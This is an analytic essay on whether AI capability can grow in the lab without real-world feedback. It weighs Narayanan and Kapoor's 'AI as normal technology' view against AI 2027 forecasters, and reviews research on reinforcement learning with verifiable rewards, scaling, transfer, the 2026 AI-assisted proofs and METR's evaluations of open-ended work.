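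### A claim about effects and a claim about capability

Readers can take either of two claims from the essay. The weaker is that AI's *effects* on the economy and society depend on diffusion. The stronger is that AI's *capability* depends on feedback from real-world use, so a company can't produce very capable AI in the lab, however much it spends on training.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly support the weaker claim, writing that their argument about impact applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called this "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. They added that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, just as disappointment with OpenAI's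 GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone to agree with them.

That makes the weaker claim, the one about effects, easy to defend but nearly irrelevant to whether capability can grow without deployment. A company could train a model that outperforms every human researcher and keep it in-house for five years, and the weaker claim would still be true. Anyone who wants to use the essay to argue against the forecasters' loop needs the stronger claim.

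The support for this argument comes from the passages on driving, tacit knowledge and experiments, which Narayanan and Kapoor present as limits on *innovation*, by which they mean building products and applications. They offer different reasons, more tentatively, for limits on methods. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and costs may also hold back new approaches. None of these reasons involves field feedback, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that recursive self-improvement in methods is "perhaps" possible.

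With older systems, a limit on applications was easy to tell apart from a limit on capability, because a general learning method could do nothing useful until engineers had built a product with it. The distinction is less clear for a language model that can draft a contract on request. If its contracts are bad because its training included no feedback on how they fared in court, then the missing feedback limits the model's capability, whatever product is built around it.

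Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes to the essay a sweeping version of the stronger claim, that each stage can advance only through feedback from later stages. That version goes too far, because R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics before any customer had used it. The example doesn't contradict a narrower version, limited to skills for which developers have no cheap check. This narrower version matters more if important work requires many of these skills.

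### Would a better learner need less feedback?

In a reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander answers the driving example by pointing to teenagers, who learn to drive within months although they practise only now and then. Some drive acceptably after just 10 to 20 hours. Any limit on how fast driving can be learned must therefore be very high. He thinks self-driving cars took decades because their software has poor data efficiency, meaning that it learns little from each example. In his view, the case for decade-long feedback loops rests on the assumption that future AI can't become more data-efficient than current AI, or at least than people. He sees no reason to believe this, and expects data efficiency to improve as AI companies get more computing power, better algorithms and more research help from AI itself.

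He treats social knowledge the same way. Some people learn a great deal about society by reading history and talking to others, with few or no formal experiments, and a sufficiently efficient model might do even better. He asks how efficient a model would have to be to learn something useful from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

Alexander is right that the two decades reflect particular methods, and that better methods could need fewer miles. The comparison understates the teenager's training a little, since ten hours of lessons come after some sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. But a pretrained model also starts with a lot of knowledge, so the argument still stands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a different doubt, that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning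 efficient everywhere. They wrote that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Neither side has strong evidence about how far data efficiency will rise.

The ChatGPT example supports Alexander's argument less than it seems to, because a model that learned about society from those conversations would be learning from deployment, though very quickly. The example is a good reply to the claim that feedback from deployment must take decades, but it doesn't show that a lab can do without that feedback.

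There is a further problem, which would remain even if data efficiency improved enormously. Suppose that a learner needs k rounds of trial and correction, one after another, and has to wait a time w for the result of each. Then

total time ≥ k × w

Better data efficiency reduces k but not w. In driving, w is a few seconds, since a driver who brakes late finds out at once. Nearly all the learning time is therefore spent on repetition, and a more efficient learner saves nearly all of it. For a drug meant to prevent a disease that develops over ten years, w is ten years. If researchers would normally need three trials in succession, the work takes 30 years. An AI that learned enough from the first trial would cut this to ten, but to get below ten it would have to predict the result without waiting for it. Running a hundred trials in parallel would produce far more data, but the results would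 still take ten years.

People who expect very fast progress have proposed ways for an AI to spend less time waiting for experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* from If Anyone Builds It lists several. An AI could think harder and find the answer in old observations. It could find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. If thinking takes few resources compared with experimenting, it could also run several complicated experiments at once and untangle the data afterwards.

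These are real options, and the first is the most powerful, because researchers have surely missed things in the data they already have. The quick tests can take years to validate. A blood marker that changes within weeks can stand in for survival over ten years, but someone first has to establish that it predicts survival, and the obvious way is to follow patients for ten years. Where researchers have already done this, an AI can use the marker straight away. They may not have validated a quick test for a new kind of drug or an untried economic policy.

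Data efficiency also does little to help people find out whether they can trust a model. If a company wants to be 95% confident that its customer-service agent makes a ruinous mistake in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, it needs to see about 3,000 representative conversations in a row without such a mistake, however few examples the agent learned from. This requirement limits how soon the company can responsibly deploy the agent but doesn't affect how good the agent is, so it supports the weaker claim about effects.

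For the forecasters, long waits matter a great deal in medicine and economic policy but much less in AI research, because even a training run as large as Beam's finished in weeks. If the wait w is only weeks, a company can repeat the loop many times a year. Slow results are therefore a good reason to expect a lab-trained model to lack some knowledge about the world, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be bad at improving AI. To support the second claim, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that AI research itself depends on something slow outside the lab.

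### The joint article of November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor made their most direct statement on this point in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with their opponents Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. The article uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

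Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived in the next decade. They disagreed about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will develop it in the lab, for instance by scaling up language models, because building it will require a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace of development. They also expect a lack of real-world data to hold back recursive self-improvement, whereas *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains from it.

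This is the stronger claim, and unlike the weaker one, it can be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years. They had earlier written in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Their claim is harder to test because they describe any kind of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". This description has some merit, since a brilliant new employee is not much use without access to the files or anyone to ask. But it also makes it partly true by definition that a lab can't build strong AGI alone. A fairer test would be to give a model the documents, tools and introductions that a new employee gets, and see whether it can do the job. If it can, it had lacked access. If it fails, and improves only after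 seeing the results of its own work, that is evidence for the stronger claim.

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor held similar views about the near future. All five thought AI might match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They disagreed about how large the gap is between benchmark scores and useful work. The *AI 2027* team considered some benchmarks of AI research engineering important evidence of how close that work is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

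The forecasters' half of this agreement quickly became outdated. At the time, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI. A year later, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone, in 2027.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their position, mostly on what a lab can do by itself. In their 2025 guide, they thought the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called it achievable in the lab, but warned that the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which he regards as glorified parameter tuning. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems.

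He expects near-term self-improvement to stay closer to the tuning end, because AI remains much better at verifiable tasks. Speed and efficiency are easy to measure, so they could improve greatly. He calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and argues that cognitive scientists don't understand it well enough, even in people, to test for it clearly. He presents his explanations of why AI lags in creativity as hypotheses, and allows for exceptions in narrow areas such as the open mathematical problems that Paul Erdős left.

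Those exceptions are a bigger problem for Narayanan's argument than he suggested. A proof checker can reward creativity without being able to grade it. If a theorem can't be proved without a new idea, a model that proves it must have produced one, and training makes that way of thinking more likely. The difficulty he describes is greatest when the outcome of creative work is hard to check, as with a new research direction whose value may take years to become clear.

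On the economy, he came closer to the weaker claim than the original essay had. He agreed that AI is already general enough to transform the economy, and said that society would overcome the remaining barriers over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving. The barriers he listed include regulation, unreliable agents, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, and tacit professional knowledge that models don't yet have. Regulation limits only the use of AI, but missing professional knowledge also limits what the models can do, so the two claims still overlap in his account.

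Later in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan addressed the forecasters' loop in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Expert reviewers had by then rejected both of the papers that AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that "hill climbing" on verifiable tasks, which means making one change after another and keeping those that raise a score, will bring quick progress on narrow goals such as making existing systems cheaper to run. They don't think it will lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress. They called this their view, not a finding, and said they would watch closely to see whether it proves correct.

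They also warned of bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because other problems are hiding them. Their example is training environments, whose importance became clear only once reinforcement learning had made them useful. The example also shows how quickly an industry can respond to a bottleneck, since AI companies were soon paying for hundreds of imitation websites. The need for real-world experiments, which Kapoor and Narayanan also list, would be much harder to solve with money.

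By November, the emphasis had moved to what institutions could do about such waits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. They ask what stops researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators might change, rather than treating the slowness of clinical trials as conclusive. In the formula, part of w comes from biology and part from paperwork. Reformers can shorten the paperwork. An AI company can't shorten it by training a better model, though a better model might well give regulators a reason to try.

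Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly, so they aren't predicting that open-ended work will stand still. The two kinds of task have no common scale, so it is hard to tell how fast the chasm is growing, or even to be sure that it is. A model might go from hour-long to week-long programming tasks while its research proposals go from poor to mediocre, and nobody can say how many hours of programming the improvement in proposals is equivalent to.

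Some forecasters would accept this description. Greenblatt also sees research taste lagging, but he expects very fast engineering to make up for much of the lag, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the missing judgment to hold back everything else.

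## What this training adds to a model, and whether it spreads

Forecasters and critics both assume that training on verifiable tasks makes models much better at those tasks. A higher score may mean that the model can do something it couldn't do before, or that it now does reliably what it used to manage once in fifty tries. If this training only makes existing skills reliable, pretraining limits how far it can go, and a company that keeps adding more of it will eventually run out of skills to improve. The forecasts also depend on the gains continuing as companies spend more, and on some of those gains carrying over to work the model never practised.

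### Counting attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. Suppose that a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves every problem 2% of the time. The trained version solves 80% of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest.

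| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

In this example, anyone who uses the model once per problem would much prefer the trained version, because training made four-fifths of the problems easy. But training also left the model unable to solve the rest, however many attempts it gets. The base model catches up at about 80 attempts per problem and eventually solves nearly all of them.

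Real models often behave like this, but not always. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems, then allowed them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell below the base model's. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

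The dispute began with the first of these patterns. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR leaves a model's reasoning bounded by that of its base model. Distillation, in which a model imitates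 a stronger model's solutions, did improve results at every number of attempts.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still thought that guessing distorted the comparison. When they counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts (k). Guessing probably does explain some of the base models' gains at high k in mathematics. It can't explain much of the same pattern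 in code, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

Researchers at Nvidia gave a different reply with ProRL, a recipe for much longer training. They argued that base models overtake trained ones only in areas the base model had already learned well, and that long training can teach new skills elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested this by giving a ProRL model and its starting model a thousand or more attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL argument, but so were 113 of the 175 losses.

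Wu and colleagues also show that comparing models on a single attempt can be misleading. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, while the model it was trained from was right 12% of the time. Given 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. On a few other kinds of puzzle, including BoxNet, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

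These results are harder to interpret because ProRL started from a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The model therefore already had skills from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, perhaps including much of what ProRL could have taught it.

### What counts as a new ability

Strictly speaking, RLVR never makes a model able to write something it couldn't write before. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model assigns some probability to every possible token, and therefore to every text of permitted length. Random typing would also produce any such text eventually. Researchers therefore have to pick a number of attempts and call a skill new if the base model fails that many times. The choice matters a great deal because small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance that a long chain of reasoning succeeds.

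*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier". Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000, and even with 1,024 attempts it has less than a 2% chance of succeeding once. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 36%, though the model has learned no new kind of step. Much of the dispute is over whether to call this a new ability or an old one made reliable.

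Training can also combine known steps into procedures that the model had never seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. They pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter, and rewarded it only when the final letter was right. They capped each answer at 256 tokens, so on hard problems the model couldn't write out every replacement and had to find valid shortcuts. With the two rules above, for example, it can go straight from "bae" to "a".

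The pretrained model had not seen such shortcuts. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, it solved 14, none of them among the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. At first the training only made the ordinary replacements more reliable. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook ordinary replacements at around 12,500, so ending the study early would have shown only improvements in existing skills.

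Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid shortcut that happened to be harmless, and imitation copies it. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts are more common, so it makes those shortcuts rarer. The main result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Its shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one pattern that training had never required.

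This is good evidence that RLVR can create procedures, at least by combining steps that the model already knows. But it comes from small, simplified settings, and the effect depended on pretraining that had organised the basic steps well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found more mixed results in chess. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games and then trained them on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose good moves that it already preferred. On hard ones, it led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. In the larger models, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed almost flat.

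Natural-language reasoning seems to fall in between. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these strategies may have been too rare in the base model to show up in so few attempts.

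Training can make a model unable to solve problems it could once solve. It favours whatever has just worked, so a rarely used method can disappear even if it is the only one that solves some other problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes much of the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The study tracked individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some that it previously couldn't, but lost the ability to solve others, which hid the gain in the total. When the training used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

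That result is hard to reconcile with how GRPO works, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The model has to become able to solve such problems at least occasionally before GRPO can help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which easier problems lead up to harder ones. If this is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found is partly due to how developers choose tasks.

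### When random rewards work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the sceptics more evidence in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so that a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a right answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Since random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain, the model can't have learned much mathematics from the verifier.

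Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours habits that are already common. This model often reasoned in computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked an equally useful habit to amplify.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who checked the baselines in several studies of this kind, say the starting score was also too low. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the experiment, puts the fair starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6.5 points and the gain from correct ones to about 14. Part of the apparent improvement probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

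Memorisation is another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the Qwen model.

Later work makes it unlikely that memory is the full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of the OLMo-2 model saved at different stages of its training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After the developers began training the model on selected, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

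Results from training with random rewards vary widely between runs. In one set of 16 runs, a model that started at 13.5% reached 80% in the best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so quoting the best run makes random rewards look far more useful than they are. In a more informative comparison, Mao and colleagues used correct rewards to train two copies of the model that had both scored 3.5%. The copies' best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. A model's score before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor predictor of how much the training will bring out.

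These experiments are a good reason to distrust any claim about RLVR that rests on one family of models and an old benchmark. But correct rewards did better than random ones even on the model where random ones worked best, so the experiments don't show that verifiers are useless.

### Returns to more computing power

Suppose that a company accepts all this and simply trains for longer. The largest public study of what happens next is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power C increases:

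R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, reaching 80% of the possible gain takes 4 times C_mid, reaching 90% takes 9 times, and reaching 99% takes 99 times.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters and predicting the rest. The results were very close to the prediction. A company can therefore try several recipes with little compute and save the large run for the one with the highest predicted ceiling. The existence of a ceiling also suggests that a single run will not keep improving a model indefinitely.

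The ceiling can be raised, however. In the study's experiments, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many popular techniques changed only how fast the model approached the ceiling. Using a bigger model helped most. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this study, notes that a much larger model surpassed the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and AI companies keep changing both.

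The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion in late 2025 from OpenAI's charts for o1. He estimated that a company needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that comes from letting a model reason 100 times as long. Ord was working from one exam and a chart without units, so the exact ratio is uncertain. His broader worry is sound, because gains that require multiplying the computing power get expensive once the starting amount is no longer small. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there is affordable, but another would take nearly four times as much computing power as pretraining.

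Results from 2026 do not show where the ceiling is for the best models. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta found that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. A straight line has no ceiling, but it looks almost exactly like the middle of an S-shaped curve, which does level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to their own runs, then nearly doubled the computing power to see which was right. The model trained on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

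Reflection's Beam run, which showed no plateau, used about 70 times as many chip-hours as Khatri and colleagues' longest run. It also used a much larger and more varied set of tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. How much more companies can gain depends on whether they can keep supplying better starting models and new tasks, as well as chips.

In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models that predicted human moves better after pretraining tended to perform better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. For the smallest model, the optimal share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The link between pretraining and later gains also appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. So reinforcement learning doesn't replace pretraining,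 and a company that neglected pretraining would get less out of every environment it bought. This is compatible with the forecasters' view, because pretraining doesn't need new customers either.

### Transfer to other subjects

All these curves measure progress on problems much like the ones in the training set. Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks the model was not trained on. It matters because nobody can build a training environment for every task.

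Early evidence suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve a model at other tasks too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on 47,000 mathematics examples. Reinforcement learning improved the model at mathematics, at other reasoning tasks and at tasks that involve little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it worse at tasks that involve little reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of only a few relevant tokens, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed those of many unrelated ones.

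*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) supports the comparison. It found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning kept their other skills better than models trained by imitation. However, the reinforcement-learning models' gains outside mathematics were limited.

Cheng and colleagues then trained models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on Huan and colleagues' collection of problems, and the earlier result no longer looked general. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but not its performance on every other task. On a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained by imitation beat the ones trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because the solutions it copied came from a larger Qwen model.

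One explanation for why skills transfer to some tasks and not others separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Training makes a model more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference spreads to new problems that the model treats as similar. The model's score rises if the same strategy works there, but if the new problem needs a different one, the model chooses the wrong strategy more often than it did before training. Whether a skill transfers therefore depends on the training problems, the new task and the habits of the base model, and is hard to predict.

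*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which trained models on artificial logic problems, gives clearer evidence of transfer. A model trained to imitate correct proofs scored 97.3% on new problems of the same kind, and one trained with reinforcement learning scored 90.3%. But only the reinforcement-learning model improved on other reasoning benchmarks. Rewards unrelated to correctness didn't improve those benchmark scores, so the gain can't have come merely from seeing logic problems or from random changes to the model. By the end of training, the model rewarded for correctness was writing about 5,600 tokens per answer, so some of what transferred may simply have been a habit of reasoning at length.

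These studies suggest that training on one kind of reasoning also improves similar kinds. The effect on more distant subjects is small and inconsistent, and sometimes negative. Almost all the tests have an answer key, so even those subjects are mostly tested with verifiable tasks. A better score on a multiple-choice science exam doesn't show whether the model would choose a better experiment.

These models are small, and their reinforcement learning covered one or two subjects. A company that trains on a million tasks from many fields may get more transfer, because training would favor strategies that work across many of them. It may also need less transfer, since it can pay for environments in each area it cares about. This evidence gives fairly strong support to the programming part of the forecasters' loop and much weaker support to the part that depends on research taste, which would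 have to come from transfer or from environments built to teach it.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the same autumn, models with far more training solved two famous problems. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas whose variables can each be true or false. A computer can find out whether some choice of values makes a formula true by trying every combination, but n variables have 2^n combinations. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. The models found algorithms whose running time grows more slowly. According to Anthropic, its model found the main algorithm with no human input.

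The algorithms have no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's begins to beat brute force only above 10^10000 variables. This hardly affects their value as evidence of what the models can do, because theorists had relied on the hypothesis for decades and were not looking for a practical algorithm.

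On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and two bodies that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

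The models could not have memorised either result. A model can recite the answers to MATH-500 because they are on the internet, but nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The models knew a great deal of published mathematics and may have assembled the proofs largely from known steps, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model did with its shortcuts and as human mathematicians do. Even so, the proofs are strong evidence that models trained in this way can produce results people did not already know.

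They don't settle whether RLVR created the ability. A model with a proof checker can also be useful even if it is very unreliable. If each attempt at a proof had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 50,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, and the checker would find it. So in mathematics, the base model's high pass@k in the table reflects a skill that anyone with enough computing power can use. Without a checker, somebody has to find the one good attempt among thousands of bad ones, so reliability on the first attempt matters much more.

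A checker's approval is also a narrow kind of success, because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not anyone can learn from it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that, as of 25 November, the proof still lacked a complete explanation written for people.

Pretraining, model size, the computing power spent on the search and, for the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's guidance contributed alongside reinforcement learning. How much RLVR contributed may not be publicly known. Anthropic or OpenAI could measure its contribution by giving the same problem, checker and computing budget to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning.

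## How models do when success cannot be checked automatically

Judging open-ended work takes experts hours, so researchers know much less about how well AI does it than about how well it does mathematics and code. They have often relied on automatic grades, even where the grades miss much of what matters. In 2025 METR compared automatic grading with human review on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, wrote code that passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but the reviewers found none of it ready to merge. That model is long out of date, and in 2026 several groups tested much stronger ones on work where passing tests would not be enough, mostly AI research.

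### METR's longer tasks and its judgment tests

METR's older tests had become too easy. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks by a third, to 228, and roughly doubled the number that take a person a working day or more, but within weeks it was short of hard tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November.

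The exponential trend continued on the long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from the news site The Information showing that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. By the same figures, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The working week is probably a 50% time horizon, meaning the model succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length.

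The doubling time is more trustworthy than the working-week figure. Cotra points out that METR more often has to guess how long people would take on the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

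An error that grew with difficulty would change the slope. If METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more of METR's data.

The models did worse on the judgment tests. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is its own researchers' job, and those researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some of the designs may still have been nearly good enough.

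In another test, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The reference scores for such a test almost have to come from human judgment, so a model whose scores differ from them is not necessarily wrong.

METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within a single model. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

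Open-ended tests remain a small part of the evidence even in METR's own assessments. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks to help METR (2026) assess the next version, Mythos 5.1. METR added a few of its own tests, including one in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report.

### A published app and two rejected papers

Open-ended work is easy to confuse with work that is just long and messy. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere run a project called CRUX, which gives AI agents long real-world tasks and studies a few attempts closely instead of scoring hundreds automatically. In the first of these "open-world evaluations", an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only one human intervention, which the researchers could have avoided.

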